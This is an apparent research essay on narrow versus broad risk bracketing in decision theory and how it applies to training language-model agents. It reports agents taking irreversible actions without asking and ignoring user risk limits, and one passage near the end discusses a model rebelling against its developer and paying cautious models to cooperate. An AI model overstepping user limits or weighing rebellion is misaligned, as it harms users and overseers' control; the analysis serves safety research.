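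A risk budget depends on the accuracy of the estimates it adds up. In tests on agents built on GPT-4o, the method in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) missed 3.9% of risky cases and flagged 36.7% of safe ones. Inflated estimates could use up the budget and stop a useful job early, but if every risk is rounded down to zero, the budget would never stop a job. When outside software keeps the total, a good result doesn't show that the model would have kept it by itself.

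### Do models estimate the total correctly?

No published study seems to have given models a series of known small risks during a job and checked their estimates of the combined risk. A current reasoning model can surely calculate 1 − 0.995^200 when asked. It is less clear whether an agent would think to do so mid-job, or would have good estimates of each risk to put into the formula.

The closest evidence is on how well agents predict their success over a whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models and found that agents generally expected near-complete success at the start, then lowered their predictions towards the actual result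 as they worked.

An agent that combines its risks correctly can still be far too optimistic about a whole run if it is slightly too optimistic about each step. In a task with 20 independent steps, a 22% chance of success corresponds to 92.7% per step, and a 77% chance to 98.7%. Overconfidence about the run therefore doesn't prove that the agent failed to combine its risks. To separate the two mistakes, an experimenter would need the agent's estimates for the steps as well as for the run.

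Models may also give unlikely harms too little weight. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a model of decision-making to behaviour in a gambling task. All the language models it tested treated unlikely events as less likely than they were, and did so more than people did. Newer models may not share this tendency.

### The same action, early and late

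To test for bracketing, an experimenter could offer the same action at different points in a job and vary how much risk the agent has already taken. Suppose the user wants the chance of any permanent data loss over the whole job to stay below 5%. The agent has already taken nine actions, each with an independent 0.5% risk, for a total risk of about 4.4%. It is now considering an optional action with a 1% risk, which would bring the total to about 5.4%.

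The agent should learn about any losses only at the end. If it knew that its first nine actions had done no harm, the chance of a loss would depend only on what it did next, and it could reasonably ignore the earlier risks.

| Position in the job | Risk already taken | What the agent sees | If it judges the action alone | If it judges all the risk it knows about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Full history | Accept | Accept |
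| Late | None | Full history | Accept | Accept |
| Late | 4.4% | Running total | Accept | Refuse |
| Late | 4.4% | Separate risks, no total | Accept | Refuse |
| Late | 4.4% | No record of earlier risks | Accept | Accept |

An agent that refuses when it sees the running total, but accepts when it sees only the separate risks, relies on someone else to add them up. The experimenter should then ask it for the total. If it answers 4.4%, it could add the risks but didn't use the total in its decision. A wrong answer would suggest that it misestimated the total. An agent that accepts even when it sees the total may be disregarding the user's limit.

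The second row matters because agents may change during a long job for other reasons. They may forget the limit, as GPT-5.5 sometimes forgot constraints in Shen and colleagues' experiments. A history without problems can also lead them to take more risks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that remembering an earlier, harmless interaction can make agents more likely to take irreversible actions without asking or checking first, but it doesn't vary how much risk the agent has already taken.

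*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates the chance that an agent ends an episode at each of 20 steps, if the episode has not already ended, and separates the effect of the step number from that of the experimental conditions. An experimenter could use the same method to analyse refusals, adding the risk the agent has already taken as a condition.

Nobody seems to have fully tested how language model agents handle small risks that add up over their actions. Psychologists use a similar task with people, in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst the balloon and lose everything earned on it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gave this task to language models but asked for the number of pumps in a single answer, so the models never had to decide whether to pump again after earlier pumps.

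### Do lottery choices predict how agents act?

Mikaelson and colleagues plan to test whether their risk profiles predict behaviour such as breaking safety rules. One reason to doubt that they will is that Fish and colleagues found that lottery choices didn't predict how risky a model's advice was. Another is that a lottery states the odds, while an agent at work usually has to estimate them.

An agent may also know about a risk but fail to avoid it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents correctly answered more than 98% of direct questions about risks, but passed fewer than 26% of tests of whether they avoided those risks when acting. Newer agents may do better.

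Most models became more cautious in poker when they had less room for loss, which Rong and colleagues tested by cutting one player's chips and leaving the other players' unchanged. But a player's chips are always in view, like the running total in the third row of the table, so this result doesn't show that a model would keep track of risks by itself.

A direct comparison would run the same models on both the lotteries and the early-and-late test. A model that is risk-neutral in lotteries, such as GPT-5.6, should still refuse the late action if it follows the user's 5% limit. Its certainty equivalent for a 20-token gamble can't show whether it will add up the risk across its actions.

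## Is broad bracketing the rational rule?

An agent that exceeds its user's 5% limit on data loss has broken an instruction. Most decision-makers have no such limit, so it is less obvious that they should judge their risks together. Philosophers and economists defend broad bracketing with two main arguments. The first is that judging risks separately can lead to a combination of choices that is worse than an available alternative whatever happens, and the second is that risks tend to even out over a long series.

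### The dominance argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A person faces two decisions at once and cares only about the sum of the outcomes.
2. If they judge the decisions separately, they will sometimes pick a pair of options that is worse than another available pair at every level of luck.
3. A rational person does not pick such a pair when they could have the better one.

It follows that a rational person does not always judge decisions separately.

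The second premise is a theorem for most attitudes to risk, as an earlier section explained. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that people who only partly bracket narrowly can choose a dominated pair. If someone maximises a weighted mix of the combined result and the separate ones, even a tiny weight on the separate results can be enough, unless their utility is linear or exponential. Using preferences fitted to their American survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker calculated that a typical respondent could give up about 183 dollars for certain through a single pair of choices.

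Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, which requires only that people prefer more money to less.

The first premise is easier to question. Suppose someone holds one investment that pays out in March and another in September. If bad news hurts when it arrives, they care about each result as well as the total, so judging the two investments separately can be rational. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed a theory of this kind, in which people gain or lose from news about what they will be able to consume later. But Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that this defence of separate judgment fails for their own experiment, where the results arrived together. The defence is also weak for someone who manages another person's money, unless the owner follows the results along the way.

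The premise also fails when the person learns of the second decision only after making the first. They may end up with a dominated pair, but they never had a chance to choose the better one. The dominance argument is therefore a reason to combine the choices one knows about, but not to guess at future ones.

Broad bracketing does not favour any particular attitude to risk. Someone who adds up all their risks and then refuses nearly every gamble still brackets broadly. Rabin and Weizsäcker caution that the frequency of dominated choices doesn't measure how much people lose by bracketing narrowly, because the loss depends on the decisions they face in life.

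### The long-run argument

Suppose an avalanche traps ten hikers. One rescue plan has an even chance of saving all ten or nobody, and another is certain to save four. Many people would choose the safe plan. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao asks which plan they would want as a policy for many such rescues. Over 100 independent rescues, the risky plan saves 500 people on average and the safe plan saves 400. The risky plan saves more people about 97% of the time.

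The average advantage grows in proportion to the number of rescues, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many rescues, the average advantage is therefore 100 times as large, but the standard deviation is only 10 times as large.

Few people face the same decision 100 times, but Zhao's argument also covers a series of different decisions, as long as the riskier option in each has the higher expected value. The series must be long, the risks must be independent, and no single decision may outweigh the rest. Zhao concludes that, under these conditions, anyone who isn't extraordinarily risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the higher expected value every time.

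The case for judging the rescues together depends largely on their outcomes being independent. If the same hidden fault in the equipment decided all 100 rescues, the risky policy would have a 50% chance of saving nobody, and someone who refused the risk for one rescue would have no reason to accept it for a hundred.

Here, an "extraordinarily risk-averse" person is someone whose utility falls exponentially as losses mount. Such a person can refuse every series, however long, because the worst possible loss grows with the length of the series, even though an overall loss becomes exponentially less likely. Zhao relies on Stephen Ross's theorem about adding risks, which applies only if utility falls more slowly than exponentially.

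### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

The long-run argument challenges any theory that counts ordinary caution as rational. The most discussed such theory is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* motivates Buchak's theory with an example of two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of one. Expected utility theory must describe both as getting less from the second cup. Buchak's theory can describe them differently because it represents the second person's caution with a risk function r, separate from how much they value coffee.

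To apply the theory to money that a person values linearly, list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Let Pⱼ be the chance of getting at least xⱼ. The gamble is then worth

x₁ + r(P₂)(x₂ − x₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is the expected value. Buchak often uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. Since p² is the chance that two independent draws both reach a given level, this chooser values a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws. For one play of Samuelson's bet, the worse draw is a loss of 100 dollars three times in four and a gain of 200 once in four, so the bet is worth −25 dollars. Longer series, with every play on a separate coin, are worth more:

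| Plays of Samuelson's bet | Value of the series (dollars) | Value per play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | −12.5 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 236 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 4,155 | 41.5 |

The expected value is 50 dollars per play, and the value per play approaches it as the series gets longer. This chooser refuses one or two plays but accepts three or more, much like Samuelson's colleague. They also bracket broadly, and they never choose a dominated combination because they always prefer a total that is better at every level of luck. A chooser can therefore be quite cautious and still avoid dominated combinations.

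### Thoma's objection

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this apparent success undermines the theory. (The paper values the hundred bets at 4,004.56 dollars, but the formula gives the 4,155 in the table.) The argument runs as follows:

1. The person would refuse a gamble once but accept a long series of such gambles.
2. Life offers a long series of risky choices, from investments to where to eat lunch.
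3. A rational person takes into account everything that would change their decision.
4. A rational person picks the best plan for the whole series and carries it out.

Together, these imply that the person should accept each gamble, including the single one that the theory was supposed to let them refuse. Over a lifetime of small gambles, they would act almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. If they value money linearly, they would be nearly risk-neutral.

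The other gambles don't need to resemble the one on offer, because the risk function applies to their combined result. Suppose a person with r(p) = p² already faces independent, normally distributed risks to their wealth. They should accept a single play of Samuelson's bet if the standard deviation of those risks exceeds about 89 dollars. Someone with 10,000 dollars in an index fund faces more than that in a day. Thoma similarly remarks that Samuelson's colleague was probably taking less favourable gambles every day through his retirement savings.

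Buchak's defenders could drop the third premise and let people choose their own bracket. Thoma replies that the theory would then give little guidance. Suppose cycling to work is the safe option and taking the train is a gamble equivalent to Samuelson's bet. A person with r(p) = p² cycles every day if they plan two days at a time, but takes the train every day if they plan three days at a time. If both ways of planning are rational, we can't work out what the person should do or will do from their attitude to risk alone.

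Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, found a related problem for Buchak's theory in the Allais paradox, one of the main examples in the theory's favour. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Buchak's theory allows this pair of preferences, which expected utility theory rules out. But when Thoma and Weisberg considered these gambles together with all the person's other risks, Buchak's model was risk-seeking under one natural way of setting up the problem.

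### Sticking to the plan

Philosophers call the policy in the fourth premise resolute choice, and many doubt that it is rational. Suppose a person with r(p) = p² plans to take one of Samuelson's bets every day for 100 days and learns each result the same evening. On the last day, the one remaining bet is worth −25 dollars to them, so they would rather refuse it, but a resolute chooser sticks to the plan and takes it.

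A sophisticated chooser instead predicts their own future choices and plans around them. They know they will refuse the last bet, so on day 99 they are in effect considering a single bet, and they refuse that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so they refuse all 100 bets. Stefánsson (2020) analyses this in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse* as a noncooperative game between the person's successive selves.

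Thoma counts the result against sophisticated choice, because on day 1 this person would pay up to 4,155 dollars to force themselves to take bets that they could take for free. Thoma adds that the backward reasoning works only if the person knows which bet is last, and people can rarely identify the last risky choice of their lives.

The timing of the results also matters more than Thoma allows. If all the results arrive at the end, someone on day 100 may still hold 99 unsettled bets, and adding one more makes the collection more valuable. Even someone with only one unsettled bet gains by adding a second, since the pair is worth −$12.50 and the single bet −$25. A person who counts the risks they already hold would therefore take every bet without any special resolve. Thoma's sophisticated chooser refuses even then, because by definition they treat each choice as if it were the first in a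 series, which amounts to leaving the earlier bets out of the bracket.

Zhao gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on one person's plans. If every rescuer chose the safe plan, fewer hikers would survive than if every rescuer chose the risky one, so each should follow the rule they would want all rescuers to follow. A cautious rescuer might answer that they control only their own decision and still prefer to play safe. Zhao replies that they would be making an exception for themselves without a reason. This reply is about fairness between people, so it can support a moral rule, but it doesn't show that the cautious rescuer is irrational.

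### Where risk aversion survives

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, accepts that a long series of bets pushes most risk-averse people towards expected value, and offers proofs under both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory. One of the theorems needs a stricter condition than the one stated, which is only that a person's aversion to a given bet always rises, or always falls, as they get richer. The utility function −e^(−0.01x) − e^(−0.02x) meets the stated condition, yet someone who has it would refuse Samuelson's bet however many plays they were offered. Ross's condition excludes such cases.

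Wilkinson mainly argues that the exceptions are important enough to keep risk aversion relevant. One exception is a choice between options with equal expected value. A risk-averse person prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or nothing, however often they face the choice. This matters little in practice, since a risk-neutral person can also take the sure amount.

Another exception is that the series may be too short. Wilkinson compares two 50-dollar donations. One is certain to cure one person of blindness, and the other has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If utility is the square root of the number cured, the risky donation becomes the better policy only after 2,540 repetitions. If utility is the logarithm of one plus the number cured, that takes 5,060 repetitions. For Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives 11, but this cannot be right, because eleven risky donations have only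 about a 10% chance of curing anyone. The formula gives about 320,000. The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case, since nobody makes that many donations.

These numbers are so large because the risky donation is only 1% better on average. Samuelson's bet has a much larger advantage relative to its risk, so three plays are enough. The long run can therefore be a few days or many lifetimes, depending on the gamble.

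High stakes are a more serious exception. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² has other risks with a standard deviation of 15,000 dollars, roughly that of 100,000 dollars held in an index fund for a year. They should accept an even chance of winning twice what they could lose as long as the possible loss is below about 16,800 dollars. Above that, they can refuse. Wilkinson gives choosing a career and deciding whether to start a war as examples of decisions that few other choices could balance. Theories that agree about everyday choices can therefore still disagree about the most important ones.

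The end of life is an exception for people who reject resolute choice. Someone with only a few risky decisions left has little to average a new risk against. Wilkinson notes that this matches the usual advice to hold safer investments as retirement approaches. Zhao concedes this exception and the one for high stakes, but maintains that they don't affect most decisions.

Wilkinson also suggests that people can stay cautious about small gambles by being more risk-averse overall, and that this doesn't require very extreme attitudes. But refusing Samuelson's bet does require them. If a person's other risks have a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars and r(p) = p^k, they would refuse a single play only if k exceeded 100,000, which means valuing every gamble by the worst of more than 100,000 draws. Such a person would refuse almost anything with a possible loss. Wilkinson's defence works for large,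 rare decisions, but it doesn't justify refusing small, favourable bets for people who take all their risks into account.

### Objections to wide brackets

Samuelson objected that adding bets adds risk, and the variance does grow. After n plays of his bet, the average total gain is 50n dollars and the standard deviation is 150√n dollars, so the variance is n times that of one play. Whether this should deter someone depends on how they weigh risk against return. If they deduct an amount proportional to the variance, the deduction grows as fast as the average gain, so if they refuse one play they will refuse any number. If they deduct an amount proportional to the standard deviation, the deduction per play shrinks, so they may refuse one play but accept a long series. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² works roughly in this second way, with a deduction of about 85√n dollars. Growing variance is therefore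 a reason for some people to refuse a long series, but it doesn't show that everyone should.

Future bets might also never arrive. Suppose a person with r(p) = p² and no other risks is offered the first of three bets. The other two might fall through, and all the results will come at the end. If the person plans to take every bet that arrives, they should accept the first only if they are at least 88% sure of getting the others. This requirement is strict, but people with savings or uncertain incomes already carry enough other risk to make one such bet acceptable. The objection is stronger for large risks, where a person would have to count on equally large opportunities later.

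A third difficulty is that a person may run out of money before they have played enough times for the wins to outweigh the losses. Suppose someone plays Samuelson's bet repeatedly and has to stop if they have nothing left. If they start with 1,000 dollars, the chance of ever going broke is under 1%. With 300 dollars it is about 24%, and with 100 dollars about 62%. The distribution of totals after 100 plays doesn't show this risk, because it includes runs in which the player would have gone broke early and then recovered by betting money they didn't have. Stakes that compound create a similar danger. A broad bracketer can allow for ruin by judging the plan as a whole, including the order of wins and losses and any point at which they would stop. Thoma mentions plans of this kind, in which a person accepts each gamble unless their wealth falls below some level.

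None of these objections supports judging each bet alone. They all concern which bets a person should group together and how they should evaluate the group. Someone can recognise the danger of ruin only by considering several bets together.

### Narrow bracketing as a way to save effort

A different defence of narrow bracketing is that broad bracketing takes too much work. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, and each further decision doubles the number. Zhang describes narrow bracketing as a simplifying heuristic, because finding the best option in one decision is easier than finding the best combination. Ellis and Freeman also suggest that narrow bracketing may be better described as a heuristic than as a bias.

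Zhang cites a more precise result by Modibo Camara. Someone with many decisions to make can maximise expected utility with a feasible amount of computation only if their utility is close to additive across those decisions. The feasible method then involves narrow bracketing. Chen Lian's theory of narrow thinking instead assumes limited information. People make each decision with imperfect knowledge of their other decisions, as if several selves were working towards the same goal without fully sharing what they know.

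These results explain why nobody can consider every risk in their life at once, but they don't justify failing to combine two choices shown together. People in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment had only four combinations to compare. The heuristic of judging risks one at a time also does more harm in some situations than in others, and a sensible person would want to know when to drop it.

The philosopher James Joyce proposed that a decision made within a small frame is rational to the extent that the person is justified in believing they would decide the same way if they considered everything. By this standard, a person can judge a small, independent gamble alone as long as they judge it by its expected value, since the wider view would recommend roughly the same choice. Thoma draws the same conclusion for people who follow Buchak's theory. People who judge small, independent gambles this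 way would get most of the benefit of broad bracketing without listing their other risks. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, give managers similar advice, arguing that with more reflection managers could make a more profitable set of decisions overall.

The shortcut fails when risks share a cause, when one loss could be ruinous, or when a person needs the total to reach a certain level. In those cases the person has to consider the risks together, but usually only the few that interact.

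### Do people who bracket broadly do better?

Experiments give only partial evidence. Rabin and Weizsäcker found that people make some decisions better when they are shown the combined results. In Gneezy and Potters' lottery, people who committed for three rounds bet more, which raised their average winnings from about 8% to 11% of the amount available. That is an improvement if they had no good reason to avoid the extra risk.

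But people who bracket broadly don't necessarily choose better. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that 21% of the men in their survey bracketed broadly, compared with none of the women. The men still chose dominated combinations about as often as the women, because they were more willing to gamble over losses. Broad bracketing can also lead to worse choices when people mispredict what they will want, as in Simonson's snack experiment, or when they add past losses to a new bet and gamble to win the money back.

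These studies mostly changed how a problem was presented or compared groups within a single survey, so they don't show whether people who habitually consider their risks together end up richer or more satisfied.

### How much each argument proves

The dominance argument makes the stronger case for broad bracketing. It applies to anyone who knows about both decisions and cares only about the total, whether they seek or avoid risk, and even if they will never face another gamble. It supports a modest rule, which is to check before choosing whether another available combination of choices would give a better total at every level of luck.

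The case for near risk neutrality depends much more on circumstances. The risks must be largely independent, and there must be enough of them, with more needed when the advantage is smaller. Each must also be small compared with the person's other risks and with what they can afford to lose. Many everyday gambles meet these conditions, so refusing them one after another is usually a mistake. But someone investing their life savings can consider all their known risks together and still reasonably choose the safer option.

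## Whether to train models to bracket broadly, and how

A person who brackets broadly adds up their own risks. A language model usually takes risks for other people, so a company that wants it to bracket broadly has to decide which risks it should add up. The model could combine the risks within one task, across one user's tasks over many years, or across every copy running at once.

### Whose risks to add

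Adding up risks is easiest to justify within one task. Those risks usually fall on the same user, who cares about the result of the whole task, and the agent can see many of them. An agent that buys 50 appliances for an office has no good reason to judge each warranty alone. But a task can also put other people at risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose user hates being late. If the car counts only the risk of lateness, it may drive far above the speed limit.

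To add up a user's risks over several years, an agent needs to know the user's savings, debts and income. It also needs to know how the user feels about the total risk, and individual choices can be a poor guide to that. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who prefers safe short-term investments but is also cautious about how much money they will have at retirement. An adviser may be unable to respect both preferences. In hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A client who judged each year separately might choose the conservative portfolio and regret it on seeing the final amounts.

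Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, which suits work such as sending emails in the user's name. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk. Users could choose among several versions with published track records, as they choose among investment funds.

A proxy agent that learns from a user's past choices may learn whether the user judges bets singly or as a group, along with their attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues say many people would refuse a single bet that wins 1,000 dollars on heads and loses 750 on tails, but would be more willing to take it a hundred times. (They give the average winnings as 250 dollars per bet, but the correct figure is 125.) A hundred independent bets of this kind have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An agent that has only seen its user refuse single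 bets would refuse all hundred, even if the user would gladly take them as a group.

Asking users for feedback can cause the same problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a particularly bad outcome, an agent could tell the user how likely that outcome was and ask whether to keep making such decisions. The user would get this question just after a loss, when they may be most inclined to judge that decision on its own. The agent could instead show the user the possible results of a year of such decisions before making any of them.

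Adding up the risks of all copies is harder to justify, because the developer's portfolio combines gains and losses that fall on different users. In the earlier example of 10,000 copies betting on separate coins for different users, the copies are almost certain to make money overall, but about half the users lose 100 dollars and get nothing from the others' winnings. The developer could fix this by collecting all the winnings and covering all the losses. It could then guarantee each user 3 dollars, and the bets would fail to cover the payments only about 3% of the time.

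The developer still has its own reasons to consider all the copies together when deciding how cautious to make the model. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the developer shares legal, moral and reputational responsibility for what its agents do, so the total number of accidents matters to it. But this doesn't justify an individual copy gambling with its user's money on the grounds that other users are likely to win.

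### Copies that fail together

Combining many copies' results removes most of the risk only if those results are largely independent. Suppose each of n copies has a result with variance σ², and any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero but ρ remains. With ρ = 0.1, a million copies reduce the variance no more than ten independent ones would.

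Copies with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy misreads a warning, others are likely to misread it too. This shared risk can be easy to miss when the average failure rate is low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version of a model has a flaw that makes 5% of its jobs fail, and that without the flaw no jobs fail. The average failure rate is 0.5%, and the correlation between any two jobs is only about 0.045. If 10,000 copies each do one job, the average number of failures is 50. If failures were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7. With the possible shared flaw it is about 150, because there is a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of about 500. The 10,000 copies therefore spread the risk only as well as about 22 independent ones would.

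There seem to be no published measurements of ρ for copies of an agent working for different users. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite flash crashes in markets with many high-frequency traders as an example of what fast, correlated automated systems can cause.

The copies' decisions can also be correlated. Copies that receive the same offer will mostly make the same choice, so each one's choice resembles a policy for all of them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses a "many-copies" argument based on this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). If each copy cares about the total and the gambles are independent, even cautious copies may prefer that all of them gamble, and they could conclude this without communicating. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that an agent may drift towards risk neutrality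 if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will do. But the argument requires the copies to decide alike while their results stay independent, and a shared flaw can make them choose the same bad gamble and lose together.

### What broad bracketing could improve

One reason to train models to bracket broadly is that it can raise average returns, but the benefit depends on how cautious the model already is. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of a small gamble's expected value when choosing for a person. If they judged many such gambles together, they could accept more of them and earn that person more on average. GPT-5.6 was already close to risk-neutral on these gambles, so bracketing broadly would add almost nothing to its average returns.

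Another reason to train models to bracket broadly is to avoid dominated choices. Even if a reasoning model can already compare the totals when asked, users rarely ask in the middle of a job, and an agent may make related choices hours apart. Training could teach the agent to check its earlier commitments before making a new one.

Broad bracketing could also help agents keep track of small risks that add up. Software outside the model can keep a running total more reliably, but only for the kinds of risk its designers anticipated, and an agent might notice others. The benefit would still be limited, because many agents in the accidents described earlier seem to have missed the danger altogether.

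### Why it could make agents too bold

If most of the training examples reward a model for accepting favourable bets, it may learn to excuse almost any gamble on the grounds that losses even out. DeepSeek-R1 has already defended a single bet by appealing to the long run. To prevent this, the training examples should include cases where considering the risks together justifies more caution, such as bets whose outcomes share a cause or 200 small risks to a user's only two backups. A model that had only become bolder would get these cases wrong.

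Users may also object if an agent bets their money in ways they would have refused. To avoid this, the agent should combine only that user's risks, show the user the total and ask for permission. When an agent can't ask, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver finds that the seatbelts in the back don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to make them late by getting the seatbelts fixed.

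Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule leaves out the harm of denying people good opportunities. The rule also doesn't specify whether to judge bets one at a time or together. Someone who is very cautious about their total savings might still want an agent to take many small, favourable and independent bets.

A more serious danger comes from models whose aims conflict with their developer's. Forethought proposes making models averse to risking their own resources, such as money or computing power, so that people can pay them to cooperate. Suppose a model thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. A risk-neutral model would want more than half of everything in return for cooperating. But suppose the model has exponential utility with r = 0.01, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It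 will cooperate in return for x dollars if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough. If broad bracketing made a model nearly risk-neutral across many gambles or copies, people could lose this protection.

Forethought avoids the problem by choosing exponential utility, under which the bracket doesn't affect choices between independent gambles. This also simplifies training, because the trainer can grade an answer without knowing what else the model expects to receive or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

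The protection doesn't extend to linked gambles, and rebellions by several copies would probably be linked. Real models would also only approximate exponential utility, as Forethought acknowledges.

The same utility would be poorly suited to investing a user's savings. With r = 0.01, a model would refuse any bet with an even chance of losing 70 dollars or more, however large the prize. Forethought therefore wants this caution to apply to the resources the model itself controls. The model's developer could pay it in a way that encourages it to take the risks its user wants, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take more risk with the fund's money.

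### What ordinary training already rewards

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. The standard objective is the average reward per attempt, or episode, so it is risk-neutral in reward. A policy that always earns 0.5 scores the same as one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise.

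This doesn't necessarily make the agent risk-neutral about money, because the developer decides how to turn money into reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes with at least 150 tokens, and 0 otherwise. If it has 100 tokens and one decision left, it should accept a bet with a 40% chance of winning 50 tokens and a 60% chance of losing everything, even though the bet loses 40 tokens on average. If it has 150 tokens, it should refuse a bet with a 90% chance of winning 100 and a 10% chance of losing 50, even though the bet gains 85 on average. Rewards for coding tasks are often all-or-nothing like this, because the program either passes the tests or fails them.

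The way a trainer calculates rewards can also determine whether an agent brackets broadly. An earlier section described a formula that pays 100 dollars times the square root of a user's tokens, and two decisions between a sure 6 tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. If a trainer puts both decisions in one episode and applies the formula to the final total, an agent earns the most on average by gambling twice. If the trainer instead applies the formula to each decision and adds the scores, the agent earns the most on average by taking the sure amount twice. A developer can therefore train broad bracketing without mentioning it, by putting several related choices in one episode and rewarding the combined result.

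When developers train models on human ratings, the models can learn to bracket as narrowly or broadly as the raters do. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a cautious user who rates every investment separately may reward an agent for choosing only safe ones, and end up with much less money. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback partly explains why larger models gave more human-like answers to the study's preference problems.

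MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2025, is short-sighted on purpose. It trains an agent to seek immediate reward, and later results don't affect the reward for earlier steps. An overseer considers the future instead, by approving actions that look useful for the task. The aim is to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn reward in ways the overseer would not want. MONA still allows broad bracketing, because the overseer can consider the risks the agent has already taken before approving another. But if the overseer judges each action alone, training gives the agent little reason to add up the risks itself.

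### Training models to be cautious

Developers can also change the objective so that bad outcomes count more. One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) used CVaR to reduce rare but harmful replies. On the prompts where models tended to score worst, its model earned a higher average reward than the alternatives, including ordinary training on human feedback. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model whose level of caution users can adjust later, including to levels not used in training, so the same model could serve both cautious and bold users.

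With CVaR, the developer still has to choose the bracket, because the length of an episode can reverse the choice that CVaR favors. If an episode is one play of Samuelson's bet, the worst 5% of outcomes average −100 dollars, so the agent should refuse. Over an episode of a hundred independent plays, the worst 5% of totals average about +1,900 dollars, so the agent should accept them all.

Dhoot and colleagues instead trained caution as part of a model's character. They wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious agent, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and specified exponential utility with r = 0.01. They put such a description in one model's prompt, then trained a copy without the description to match the prompted model's word probabilities, using 960 open-ended situations. They did this with two models from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

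In one of their test questions, the model has a balance of 70,000 dollars and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining 28,000 dollars, and the second has a 78% chance of gaining 890,000 dollars. If the chosen gamble fails, the model loses its whole balance. The second gamble is worth far more on average, but a model with the target utility picks the first because it has a lower chance of losing everything.

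Putting the description in the prompt made all four models cautious. Training worked about as well for the Gemma models but less well for the Qwen models. Describing the model as a certain kind of agent was more effective than giving it rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made training less effective.

When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, their best trained Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time. Qwen models trained directly on the original question format chose it only 46% to 57% of the time. For Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

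The training had side effects. All four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards, which reflects a change in patience rather than bracketing. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution. The Gemma models also became somewhat more cautious with a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a sign that the training generalises, but it could be a drawback for Forethought's plan, which calls for a model that is cautious with its own resources but still takes the risks its user wants.

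None of these results shows whether the models bracket broadly. Because the models were trained toward exponential utility, testing this would require linked gambles.

### Prompts, steering and interfaces

Prompting is the easiest method to try. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which made their answers modestly more rational on both preference and belief problems. The instruction did not reduce the biases when combined with further useful information. It also doesn't specify which gambles to consider together, so a model can follow it by maximising expected utility for each gamble separately. An instruction to combine outcomes would have to specify which risks to add and who bears them.

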